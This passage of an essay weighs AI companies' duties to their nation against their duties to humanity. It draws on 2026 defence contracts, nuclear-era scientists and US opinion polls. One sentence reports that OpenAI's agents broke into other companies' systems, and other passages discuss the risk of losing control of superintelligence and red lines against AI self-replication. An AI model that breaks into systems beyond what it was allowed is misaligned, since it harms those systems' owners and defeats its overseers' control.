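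Chinese developers such as DeepSeek have also released models that anyone can download and run on their own computers. Whatever their motives, a hospital in Lagos that runs such a model doesn't have to send its patients' data to China, and no government can later cut off its access. An army or a criminal gang that downloads the model can also keep its data to itself and can't be cut off.

### Where the two commitments conflict

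Serving the nation and serving humanity often require the same thing. Organisations in Anthropic's pilot programme reported at least 129,000 verified software flaws between April and July 2026, though unwire.hk notes that Anthropic hasn't published how serious they were or how many had been fixed. If an American agency finds a flaw in software used worldwide and reports it to the maker, a clinic in Kenya becomes safer too, but the clinic stays exposed if the agency keeps the flaw secret to break into foreign computers.

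The companies' limits on government customers show whom they had in mind.

| Rule | Whom it mainly protects |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's contracts: no mass surveillance of Americans | Americans |
| OpenAI's Pentagon contract, as amended in March 2026: no deliberate domestic surveillance of US persons | Americans |
| OpenAI's July 2026 principles: no mass surveillance by a government within its own jurisdiction | Whoever lives under the government that buys the AI |
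| The same principles: no use of force without appropriate human judgement | Mostly people abroad, when the customer is American |
| The same principles: no help with war crimes or gross violations of human rights | People everywhere |
| Anthropic's October 2026 rules: no software for targeting or firing weapons | Mostly people in war zones |

The first three rules give a Pakistani little protection if an American agency collects his phone calls in bulk. OpenAI's March amendment did give him some indirect protection, since the Pentagon confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services. The rules against harming people abroad also leave more room for interpretation. In its July principles, OpenAI doesn't rule out helping to choose military targets, though it promises closer scrutiny.

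The conflict is sharpest in the OpenAI Charter's commitment to assist a safer rival. If the project closest to AGI were Chinese, careful and well-intentioned, the Charter would require OpenAI to help it. The American and Chinese governments would probably both regard that as unthinkable.

### Can a company serve humanity by helping democracies lead?

OpenAI tries to reconcile the two commitments in its July principles. It writes that "our duty is to all of humanity", so its interests are broader than any one government's. But it warns that the balance of power could shift against democracy, human rights and the rule of law if authoritarian states had advanced AI and America and its allies did not. It therefore expects to work with America and its allies on national security. Altman was blunter in July 2024. According to Big Think, he called who will control the future of AI "the urgent question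 of our time" and argued that it had to be America. Amodei has also defended a lead for democracies in his essays.

This is a better-values claim with two further premises. One is that the company's help makes a difference. OpenAI replaced Anthropic within a day, so the Pentagon would apparently have had advanced AI whichever of the two had refused. Companies often excuse a harmful contract by saying that somebody else would do the work. If that is true, it also reduces the good that their contract does. A company makes more difference if its model is much better than the alternatives, or if it can get safeguards into the contract that a competitor wouldn't have asked for.

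The other premise is that the help won't add more danger than it removes, for example by making China more afraid and less careful. Tools that protect American hospitals from hackers probably meet this condition, but tools for disabling Chinese missiles might not.

Even if both premises are true, the argument supports giving democracies enough AI to defend themselves, which is much less than allowing every lawful use. OpenAI also admits that some important American allies "may not fit neatly within a democracy-based framework", and that strategic alignment may count in their favour, though it shouldn't decide the matter by itself. The more weight OpenAI gives to strategic alignment, the less it can rely on an argument about democracy. To its credit, OpenAI reserves the right to end a partnership with any government that persistently departs from its principles. A company would pass the switch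 test if it would do this to an American government that had stopped answering to its voters.

People in third countries still have reason to ask how they benefit. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) lists new cyberdefence partnerships with Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, France, Germany, Poland, the Netherlands and European Union institutions, as well as existing work with Britain. No country in Africa, Latin America or South Asia is on the list. The same tools can help attackers, which may justify starting with a few trusted governments, but it is less clear why that would exclude democracies such as India and Brazil.

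### The charge of commercial interest

Some critics think these principles mainly serve the companies' business. The Decoder described Altman's five principles of April 2026 as a justification for OpenAI's business decisions. For example, he presents buying huge amounts of computing power as a step towards universal prosperity. The Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) is similarly sceptical about the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing. The prospectus contains the phrase "Company Purpose" 42 times, along with a warning that "we cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose".

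A warning like that proves little, since lawyers routinely put warnings about many kinds of risk into a prospectus. The money from defence contracts isn't strong evidence either. Anthropic's Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million, about 1% of the $17 billion in revenue it reported for the third quarter of 2026. If business explains the turn to national security, the companies probably care less about the contracts than about the goodwill of the government, which controls chip exports and decides how strictly to regulate AI.

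Two of Anthropic's decisions suggest that it will lose money for a cause, though in both cases the cause was at least partly national. It didn't give in to the Pentagon, even though it warned that the Pentagon's designation could cost it billions of dollars. It also gave up revenue when it cut off Chinese-owned customers, but that decision could help its business in the long run because it made it harder for Chinese firms to learn from its models.

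### Karp and Zamiska on what engineers owe

In *The Technological Republic* (2025), Alex Karp and his Palantir colleague Nicholas Zamiska argue from the debt engineers owe to their nation, not from benefits to humanity. The American government and military funded much of the early work on computers and the internet. Karp and Zamiska think Silicon Valley then lost interest in national purposes and spent its talent on advertising, shopping and photo-sharing apps. They conclude that its engineers are obliged to help defend the country and work out what it stands for. They also expect AI weapons to become as important for deterrence as nuclear weapons have been, and they don't expect America's adversaries to hold back from building them.

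This is a version of the fair return argument for special duties to compatriots, and part of it is convincing. A company whose data centres depend on an army's protection should contribute its share to national defence, even if it has promised to benefit humanity.

But a debt doesn't usually let the creditor choose any form of repayment. A doctor who trained at public expense can repay the public by treating patients or paying taxes, and she doesn't have to help the army interrogate prisoners. Karp and Zamiska would need to explain why engineers should repay their debt in weapons rather than, for example, medical research.

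Many of the engineers also owe other countries. A researcher who grew up in Chennai and studied at one of India's public institutes of technology may owe more to Indian taxpayers than to American ones. The symmetry problem also arises, because a Chinese engineer trained at public expense owes China the same kind of debt. If Karp and Zamiska reply that the Chinese engineer shouldn't help an autocracy, they are appealing to better values as well as to the debt.

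A debt to the nation also differs from a duty to obey its current government. When Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans, it could have claimed to be honoring its debt to them. Palantir sells software to the armed forces, so its executives have a commercial reason to think that patriotism means cooperating with the Pentagon, though their argument could still be sound.

### To whom a company can owe special duties

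A president has special obligations to Americans because of his office, but most of a chief executive's obligations have little to do with nationality. If Anthropic promises a hospital in São Paulo that its data will stay private, it owes the hospital as much as it would owe one in Ohio. It also owes fair treatment to an employee from Poland and honest accounts to an investor from Taiwan. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) lists the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC among six companies that bought $26 billion of Anthropic's shares when it listed in November.

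A company seems to have weaker grounds for national partiality than a government has. It has to obey American law, and it owes Americans a fair return for what they have contributed. OpenAI's July principles make a fairly modest claim of this kind. They call the United States the company's "home jurisdiction", which gives it "both a practical and civic reason to engage constructively with U.S. institutions". Chhabra's statement to the Senate for Anthropic went much further, describing a responsibility to put America's national security first.

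The Pentagon's best reply is that nobody elected Altman or Amodei, so they shouldn't decide what humanity needs and then overrule an elected government. This is a strong objection to a company that secretly weakens its product or uses its market power to dictate foreign policy, but a much weaker one to a company that openly declines a contract. A printer who refuses to print a government's leaflets isn't governing anyone, as long as the government can go to another printer. Deferring to Washington also gives only Americans a say, though about 96% of humanity lives outside the United States.

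When a company claims a duty to humanity, humanity can't enforce it. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue a public benefit corporation for neglecting its public purpose. OpenAI made some stronger commitments to American state officials when it restructured in 2025. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors these commitments, OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when they make decisions about safety and security. This constrains the directors on paper, but enforcement relies on officials who answer to Americans.

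### What would show that the mission still matters

Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, quotes the political scientist Sarah Kreps, who thinks the real test will come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". This seems right, but who benefits matters as much as the cost. A company that loses money to protect Americans shows that it has principles, but those principles may not extend to anyone else. A large sacrifice that mainly helped foreigners would be better evidence that they do.

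AI companies could benefit humanity through gifts. According to Ortutay, Anthropic has promised 5% or more of its shares to a fund for the public benefit, and the founders say they will give away 80% of their wealth. At the listing price, 5% of the company was worth about $55 billion, or less than $7 for each person alive. How much this money helps people abroad depends on where it goes. It could do enormous good if it bought malaria drugs, but much less for them if it paid for retraining in California.

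Rules that protect foreigners are also evidence of how an AI company weighs humanity against its nation. Anthropic announced on October 8 that customers may not use Claude to build targeting software or to weaponise drones, according to NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing*. Anthropic gave up less by doing this than it would have a year earlier, because the Pentagon was already removing Claude. The rule would be stronger evidence if Anthropic kept it after the Pentagon offered to take Claude back, or applied it to a large contract with an American ally.

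Slowing down would help everyone a dangerous model might harm. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that new systems are safe, and not to bend to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, finds the prospectus much less bold and concludes that Anthropic won't slow frontier AI development on its own, because it thinks slowing down works only if the whole industry does it. Amodei's promise is compatible with this reading if Anthropic would delay an unsafe model but wouldn't otherwise hold back.

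At the end of September, the company had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments and owed $69.8 billion for purchases and leases within a year, so it could afford a delay. Financial pressure will grow later, because its commitments total about $895 billion. Its founders hold just over half of the votes, so ordinary shareholders can't force them to release a model early, but it is also hard for anyone else to stop them. A separate trust elects four of the seven directors, though Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

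Outsiders would also learn a lot from the contracts that companies turn down. OpenAI plans to build "case law" from its decisions about government customers, but it has promised only to share these precedents within the company. It could publish short summaries without revealing secrets. For example, it could report that it had refused to help an unnamed ally monitor journalists abroad. Outsiders would also learn something if the published refusals all protected people in rich democracies.

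OpenAI could also say whether it still promises to stop competing with a safer rival and start assisting it, and whether that promise covers a Chinese project. American law might forbid OpenAI to assist such a project, but OpenAI could still stop competing with it.

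## Nuclear scientists between nation and humanity

An AI researcher has less power than the head of her company, but she can still help her country lead, argue for restraint, resign, or give what she knows to a rival. Different physicists who built the first nuclear weapons made each of these choices. Many of them were born abroad. Leo Szilard and Edward Teller came from Hungary, James Franck and Klaus Fuchs from Germany, Joseph Rotblat from Poland and Niels Bohr from Denmark. Their loyalty to America or Britain came partly from gratitude for refuge from the Nazis.

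### Fear of a German bomb

Two chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and Szilard feared that Germany would use it to build a bomb. In August 1939 he and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt, and Szilard pressed the American government to start its own programme. Germany's programme made little progress. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Virtual Tour* quotes Einstein's later remark that he "would have never lifted a finger" had he known the Germans would fail.

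Rotblat hated the idea of an atomic bomb, but he joined the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build one, because he thought the Allies could stop Hitler from using such a weapon only by threatening to retaliate. *Rotblat Account* describes a conversation in March 1944 in which the project's head, General Leslie Groves, remarked that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat had no illusions about Stalin, but thousands of Russians were dying every day in the fight against Germany, and he felt that Groves was betraying an ally.

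By then Rotblat doubted that Germany could finish a bomb in time. According to *Joseph Rotblat*, he stayed because the Germans might still find a shortcut. When he learned in late 1944 that they had given up long before, he resigned, then sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. He had joined only because of the German threat, so once it was gone he didn't think he owed the Allies any more work on the bomb.

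Rotblat's departure didn't stop the project or start a debate. Security officers had a false dossier accusing him of planning to spy for the Soviets. Their chief admitted that it was worthless, but still forbade Rotblat to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. Rotblat later asked why others had stayed. Many were curious whether the bomb would work, some hoped it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. Most, he thought, were content to let other people decide how to use their work. Only the hope of saving American lives appeals to loyalty, and it is a serious reason, since an American physicist could well think he owed something to the soldiers who were about to invade Japan.

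Szilard stayed, but tried to limit how America used the bomb. In *A Petition to the President of the United States*, Szilard (1945) explained that he and his colleagues had until recently feared an atomic attack on America, but Germany had since surrendered. He dated the petition July 17, 1945, the day after the first atomic test, and sixty-eight members of the project's Chicago laboratory signed it. In the closing lines, reproduced in *The Atomic Bomb*, the signatories asked President Truman to publish detailed surrender terms before using the bomb and, if Japan refused them, to consider his moral responsibilities before deciding whether to use it. They didn't ask him to rule out using it. The petition didn't reach Truman before the bombing of Hiroshima on August 6.

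In June, Franck and six colleagues in Chicago, including Szilard, had made a more strategic argument. The Franck Report predicted that Soviet scientists could repeat the American work within a few years, whatever America did to hide it. Attacking without warning would make other countries trust America less and make it harder to get the international agreement America would soon need. The report therefore suggested demonstrating the bomb to other countries' representatives in a desert or on a barren island.

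Four senior scientists, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, advised the government that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. They acknowledged an "obligation to our nation" to help save American lives. But Franck's committee also wanted to protect Americans, whose cities a future enemy might bomb. Both groups could claim to be loyal, and they disagreed mainly about what would keep Americans safe.

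### Telling the Soviet Union

Bohr expected an arms race after the war and thought that only international control could prevent it. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) recounts that he met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt that August. He urged them to tell the Soviet Union about the atomic bomb project and start negotiating. In an extract published by the Nuclear Museum, he argued that early consultations between the wartime allies could create the trust they would need to cooperate on other problems.

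Bohr's own country was under German occupation, and he was a citizen of neither America nor Britain. But he accepted that their leaders had the right to decide, and took his argument to them. Churchill thought Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes". Bohr believed he had made an impression on Roosevelt, but he mainly led Roosevelt to suspect him of being a security risk.

His first step would have revealed little, because Soviet spies had already reported the project. Klaus Fuchs, a German communist who had fled to Britain, began passing secrets to Moscow in 1941. He became a British citizen the next year and continued spying after moving to Los Alamos. He believed that Britain and America were deliberately letting Germany and the Soviet Union fight each other to death. Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old American physicist, offered the Soviets information on his own initiative in 1944. He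 later said he had feared what America might do with a monopoly on atomic weapons, especially if a depression followed the war.

Fuchs put communism above his oath to Britain. Hall's reason was closer to cosmopolitan impartiality, since someone in a third country might also have preferred two nuclear powers to one. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, copied the American design, and historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviets a year or two. Fuchs served nine years in prison, but the American government never prosecuted Hall.

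Even someone who shared Hall's fear could object that he armed Stalin without asking for anything in return, whereas Bohr wanted America to use the secret to obtain an agreement that would protect both sides. And nobody could hold Hall responsible if he had misjudged Stalin. Spying also damaged the cause of international control. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, American support for it fell sharply when news broke in February 1946 of a Soviet spy ring. The news concerned other spies, since nobody had yet caught Fuchs or Hall.

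### How the Baruch Plan failed

In January 1946 the American secretary of state set up a committee, under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, to propose a system for the international control of atomic energy. Its expert consultants, led by Oppenheimer, wrote most of the report. The other consultants knew little about the subject, so Oppenheimer taught them the physics and then drafted much of it himself.

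Oppenheimer and his colleagues thought inspections alone wouldn't be enough, because a country could disguise a weapons programme as a power programme. They wanted a United Nations authority to own all uranium mines and every dangerous plant. It would spread the plants among several countries, so that no country would be far ahead if the system collapsed. Governments could still run power stations on "denatured" fuel, which he hoped would be very hard to turn into bombs. Other scientists rightly criticised this idea at once.

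Truman then chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom conservatives in Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. Baruch didn't want to be a "messenger boy" for other people's plan. On June 14, 1946, he presented a harsher version to the United Nations and said it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). The Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko answered five days later with his own plan.

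| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium mines | The UN authority owns them | Private industry can run them, under the authority's supervision | Governments keep control |
| America's bombs | America gives them up in stages and may build more meanwhile | The same, but only after a survey of Soviet resources | America destroys them within three months |
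| Violations | A balance of plants protects the other countries | Swift punishment, with no veto | Each country punishes its own violators, and the veto remains |

Under Baruch's version, America could have learned where Soviet uranium was and then walked away. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, compared this to asking the Soviets to show their only two cards before America decided whether to keep playing. Baruch also insisted on abolishing the veto, which gained America little, because any country could go to war over a serious violation whether or not the Security Council agreed. In December, ten members of the UN's atomic commission voted for the plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained.

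Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that Baruch's changes weren't decisive. Stalin was fully committed to a Soviet bomb and wouldn't accept foreign inspectors. Inspections thorough enough to reassure America would also have shown it what to attack. Many American officials supported negotiations mainly to please the public or embarrass the Soviets. Zaidi and Dafoe think an agreement would have required very different circumstances, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or equal military power. America and China are much closer to equal in AI than America and the Soviet Union were in atomic weapons, so they may find it easier to agree on a fair exchange.

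American leaders also misjudged how long their lead would last. In September 1944 the science advisers Vannevar Bush and James Conant warned that other countries could catch up within four years. Groves usually said that the Soviets would need twenty. The Soviets took about five years from the warning. Secrecy rules kept Groves's critics from challenging him, and people assumed that he knew best because he knew the most secrets. An official who hears that her country will stay ahead in AI for a decade should therefore ask whether independent experts have seen the evidence.

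Scientists had little influence after Baruch's appointment, and many officials thought them naive. Kennan, who later described government as an agent of its society, said the scientists he met in 1946 were politically "as innocent as six-year-old maidens". Zaidi and Dafoe advise technical experts to learn how politics works and find allies, but also warn against drawing firm conclusions from a single episode. Their evidence about America was much better than their evidence about the Soviet Union.

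### Oppenheimer, Teller and Sakharov

In October 1949, two months after the first Soviet test, a panel of government advisers led by Oppenheimer opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Most of them thought the bomb could become a weapon of genocide. If the Soviets built one and used it, America could retaliate about as effectively with its many atomic bombs as with a hydrogen bomb. Oppenheimer therefore thought he could advise restraint without endangering his country.

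Two of the advisers, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted America to invite other countries to join it in promising not to develop the weapon. They thought America could probably detect a foreign test without inspectors. Parfit's argument supports this kind of agreement, in which a nation restrains itself on the condition that others do the same, but Truman never tried it.

Teller expected the Soviets to build a hydrogen bomb whatever America did, and he lobbied hard for an American one. He believed that scientists should find out what is possible and leave the decision to elected leaders. Truman ordered the work to go ahead in January 1950. America tested a hydrogen bomb in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a comparable one three years later.

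Andrei Sakharov joined the Soviet effort in 1948, before Truman's decision. He knew that he was arming a dictatorship, but he thought the world would be safer if neither side had a monopoly. In his memoirs he agreed with Teller that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or as weakness. But if Oppenheimer was right that atomic bombs were enough to deter an attack, America could have waited for evidence of a Soviet test.

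Sakharov later concluded that radioactive fallout from each large test would eventually harm thousands of people around the world, most of whom had no part in the Cold War. He tried and failed to persuade the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev to stop testing. After he published an essay in 1968 calling for intellectual freedom and cooperation with the West, the government took him off secret work. In 1980 it exiled him to the city of Gorky for almost seven years.

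Oppenheimer also suffered for his advice. In 1954 the government withdrew his security clearance after a hearing at which Teller testified against him, but he kept his job as director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Telling one's own government it is wrong took far more courage in the Soviet Union, and it may in China today.

### What Pugwash achieved

In July 1957, 22 scientists from ten countries, including America, the Soviet Union and China, met in the Canadian village of Pugwash to discuss nuclear weapons. Rotblat helped to organise the meeting, and many more followed. Participants spoke privately and as individuals, though Soviet scientists needed their government's permission to attend.

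At these meetings, Americans and Soviets developed ideas for using sealed automatic instruments to verify a test ban. The 1963 treaty didn't require them because it still allowed underground tests. From 1964, American participants also tried to convince Soviet colleagues that missile defences would speed up the arms race, since each side would build more missiles to overwhelm the other's defences. The two governments limited such defences in 1972. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista gives these contacts substantial credit for the limits, although the defences' expense and unreliability were also reasons to limit them.

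Pugwash can fairly claim to have supplied arguments and personal contacts that governments later used. It didn't stop the arms race, and the world had more than 60,000 nuclear warheads by the mid-1980s. Holdren notes in *Retrospective* that Rotblat and the Pugwash organisation shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into other companies' systems, employees of several AI companies published a joint letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had more than 1,200 signatories the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*) and 1,324 by August 2 (Willison, 2026). The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon.

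The signatories wrote that the leading companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. Each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They therefore asked the American government to support work with other countries on technology and rules that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", though they didn't ask for a slowdown now.

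This helped the organisers attract people who disagreed about many things. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thinks pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he thinks planning is better than panicking in a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI hopes the tools won't become excessive.

Some comments addressed the conflict between nation and humanity directly. Shantanu Jain of OpenAI, quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms to pace AI*, wrote that companies and countries have an interest in going as fast as possible, even if humanity would be better off going slower. Christian Ryan of Anthropic, who described himself as "a foreign national", thought an American-backed effort was vital for both the liberties of the free world and "the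 prosperity of all". This is a better-values claim because he expects people outside America to benefit too.

Szilard and his co-signers had no power over the bomb, but some of these signatories run the AI companies or lead their research. They could slow down their own work, so it is fair to ask why they need the US government. They answer that a company that slows down alone may only fall behind. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who now works at Thinking Machines, wants companies to start designing the tools voluntarily before the government gets involved.

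Signing a public letter is also a much smaller sacrifice than resigning, as Rotblat did, but such a letter can help people who would cooperate only if others did. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* covers an earlier letter about the Pentagon's demands, in which staff argued that officials could divide the companies only if nobody knew where the others stood.

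Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the July letter, while Meta declined to comment. Altman said the industry might have to pace development so that society could prepare. He also said the break-in had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

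The American government has so far done little of what the signatories asked. In September it agreed to an AI dialogue with China and signed the audit accord with six companies, but neither provides a way to pace automated research. Trump's rejection of "globalist" regulation in November made an international system less likely. The letter's influence on these decisions is hard to judge. Amodei's September essay took up the letter's central idea, but he had signed the letter.

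### Chinese and Western scientists

The July letter was addressed to Washington, and none of the companies The Indian Express lists is Chinese. A Chinese official could easily see the letter as a plan for America to set the pace for everyone. But Chinese scientists have joined other appeals. Since 2023 the International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought them together with Western colleagues such as Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The best-known Chinese participant is Andrew Yao, who, like Bengio and Hinton, has won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science.

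At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, they recalled how scientists and governments had helped avert nuclear war, and proposed red lines for AI. One was that no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. Another was that no system should be able to help people build weapons of mass destruction. Leading scientists in both countries had therefore identified, in the first of these red lines, much the same danger as the July letter did two years later. Yao also signed the Future of Life Institute's 2025 call for a prohibition on superintelligence.

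In 2023, staff from OpenAI and Anthropic also held private talks in Geneva with experts from Tsinghua University and other Chinese state-backed institutions.

These dialogues have the same strengths and weaknesses as Pugwash. The participants can agree on technical facts before their governments are ready to negotiate, but they can't make commitments on anyone's behalf. Many of the Chinese participants work at universities or state-backed institutes, so they may not speak for companies such as DeepSeek. They may also agree with Western colleagues privately but be unable to say so publicly.

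### What is different about AI

The nuclear physicists worked for governments at war. An AI researcher usually works for a company, and she doesn't betray America by leaving OpenAI. But if she then joins Anthropic, she has hardly left the race. She may also own shares worth millions, which gives her a stronger financial reason to stay than the career worries Rotblat described.

The physicists also had a clear test during the war. Rotblat joined because he feared Germany would build a bomb, and left when he learned that it wouldn't. A researcher who works on superintelligence only because she believes China is racing to build it needs a similar test, and should write down in advance what would change her mind. If Dung and his co-authors are right that China isn't yet racing to superintelligence, her position resembles Rotblat's in 1944, except that the evidence is less clear and China could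 still start racing.

Unlike the atomic bomb, AI is also a commercial product. The same model might design medicines, write software and find weaknesses in a power grid. So a researcher who refuses to work on AI gives up more good than a physicist who refused to build bombs, and governments would find a ban harder to accept. Separating safe uses from dangerous ones is difficult too. Developers who rely on built-in safeguards to make a downloadable model harmless are repeating Oppenheimer's mistake about denatured nuclear fuel, because users can remove the safeguards.

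Zaidi and Dafoe add that AI is harder to monitor than nuclear weapons and its dangers are harder to understand before anything goes wrong. They also point out that extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can be sure of retaliating, whereas nobody can see a similar limit to the military value of AI. But many more people understand how AI works than understood the bomb in 1945, so a modern Groves would find it harder to silence his critics.

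The largest difference concerns accidents. Before the first atomic test, physicists calculated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory, later wrote that accepting Nazi slavery would have been better than taking that chance. According to the novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed him, he would have stopped the project if the odds had been worse than about three in a million. Hans Bethe, who did some of the calculations, disputed this account and said the explosion could not have ignited the atmosphere.

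No comparable calculation can rule out losing control of a superintelligence, and many AI researchers put the risk of catastrophe far above three in a million. A patriotic physicist could expect America to control any bomb it built. A patriotic AI researcher who can't expect the same of a superintelligence may protect her compatriots better by telling their government to slow down.

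## What the public says about national AI leadership and cooperation

Public opinion partly supports scientists who ask their government to slow down. Most Americans want stronger safety rules for AI even if these slow development, but most also want their country to lead in AI. The size of each majority depends heavily on how pollsters ask the question.

### Whether it matters that America leads

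Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a survey of 3,488 American adults from June 22 to 28. Of those surveyed, 43% said it was extremely or very important for the United States to be "the world's leader" in developing AI, 34% said it was somewhat important, and 22% said it was not too or not at all important. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say it was extremely or very important (54% vs. 34%), and people over 64 were more than twice as likely to say so as people under 30 (56% vs. 26%).

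Gallup and Pew may have found much the same opinion, although support looks much stronger in Gallup's survey. Gallup worked on the survey, which came out in September 2025, with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-profit that wants America to stay ahead in technology. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, report that 79% of adults thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Adding Pew's "somewhat important" group to its top two gives 77%. A politician could use the Pew survey to claim either that most Americans think leadership is important or that most don't think it very important.

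RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports a spring 2025 survey in which 2,000 adults rated the importance of American leadership in AI from 0 to 10, where 10 meant "critical to U.S. national interest". It found that 37% chose 10 and 72% chose at least 6. This scale partly measures a factual belief, because a Brazilian could agree that leadership in AI is critical to America's interests without wanting America to have it.

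Few Americans think their country is ahead. In Pew's survey, 36% said China was more advanced in AI, 12% said the United States was, 18% called them about equal and 33% weren't sure. Only 15% expected the United States to have the most advanced AI in ten years, according to Semafor's *Americans less confident in leading AI than 1965 space race* (2025). Many people who are asked about giving up "America's lead" therefore don't think America has one.

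Evidence about the Chinese public is less direct. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Chinese Public Values Global Leadership More than Americans Do* reports that 90% of people surveyed in China from April to June 2025 wanted their country to play an active part in world affairs, compared with 60% of Americans who wanted the same for the United States. An active part could mean leading in AI or helping to write a treaty about it. People in China may also hesitate to tell a pollster that they disagree with their government's ambitions.

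### Whether to slow down for safety

Two national polls in late September 2026 measured views on the pace of AI. In the first, 64% of 2,140 adults thought AI in America was developing too fast and 8% thought it was developing too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Among Democrats, 76% thought it was developing too fast, as did 54% of Republicans.

The second poll, of 1,202 adults, asked what American AI companies should do. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, an Egyptian news report, adds that 14% wanted them to keep the current pace and 5% wanted them to go faster. More people wanted companies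 to stop or slow down (77%) than found development too fast (64%). One reason may be that the Quinnipiac answers mentioned safety, which gives people a reason to choose them.

Support for safety rules is even higher. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported requiring companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it. In Gallup's poll, 80% preferred keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, 9% preferred developing AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules, and 11% were unsure. Among Republicans, 79% preferred keeping the rules. Gallup didn't ask which rules people had in mind, so they might disagree about any particular one.

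Many people must want both leadership and restraint. If 79% of Gallup's respondents called a lead important and 80% wanted to keep the rules, at most 41% can have rejected either view, so at least 59% held both. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports that 69% of Quinnipiac's respondents thought it important to stay ahead of China, so at least 55% wanted both this and the safety standards.

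The two answers are consistent, but they don't show which aim a person would give up if she had to. Claims Journal makes the same point about competition with China and AI safety.

Americans rate AI safety as more important than competing with China when they judge each aim separately. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that about 8 in 10 thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly under half said the same about competing with China. Stephanie Stewart, a Utah science teacher who took part in the poll, objected to the idea that America has to do something merely because China is doing it.

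### Whether to cooperate, and with whom

Americans prefer developing AI with friendly countries to developing it alone. In Gallup's survey, 42% wanted the US to work with a broad coalition of allies and friendly countries, 19% with only its closest allies, and 14% alone. Democrats favoured the broad coalition more than Republicans did (58% against 30%), but only 19% of Republicans wanted the US to work alone.

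The AI Policy Institute, an American group that campaigns for more caution, asked 1,007 likely voters about coordinating with allies on AI standards. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 55% were in favour and 26% against. Restrictions on adversaries were more popular, especially among Republicans. Export controls on AI had the support of 72% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats.

China isn't an ally, so these answers reveal little about cooperation with it. In July 2025, the Chicago Council on Global Affairs asked about relations with China in general. 53% favoured friendly cooperation and engagement, while 44% wanted to limit China's growth, according to Zhou (2025), in *US public sees China in more positive light*, an article in China's state-run China Daily. More than half still favoured cooperation in the Council's 2026 survey.

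People who want good relations with China in general may still not want to cooperate on AI. American Compass, a think tank that wants the American economy to depend less on China's, found that Americans preferred closer economic cooperation to further separation by 66% to 12%, but that most were sceptical about sharing technology. A pollster asking about cooperation on AI safety would first have to explain that it could involve sharing very little technology, for example if each government only told the other about accidents.

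In a June 2024 poll of 1,040 Americans, the AI Policy Institute came close to asking about a treaty. TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition* reports that 50% wanted the United States to use its advantage to prevent any country from building a powerful AI system, through safety restrictions and strict testing. Another 23% wanted it to build powerful AI as fast as possible and gain a decisive advantage over China.

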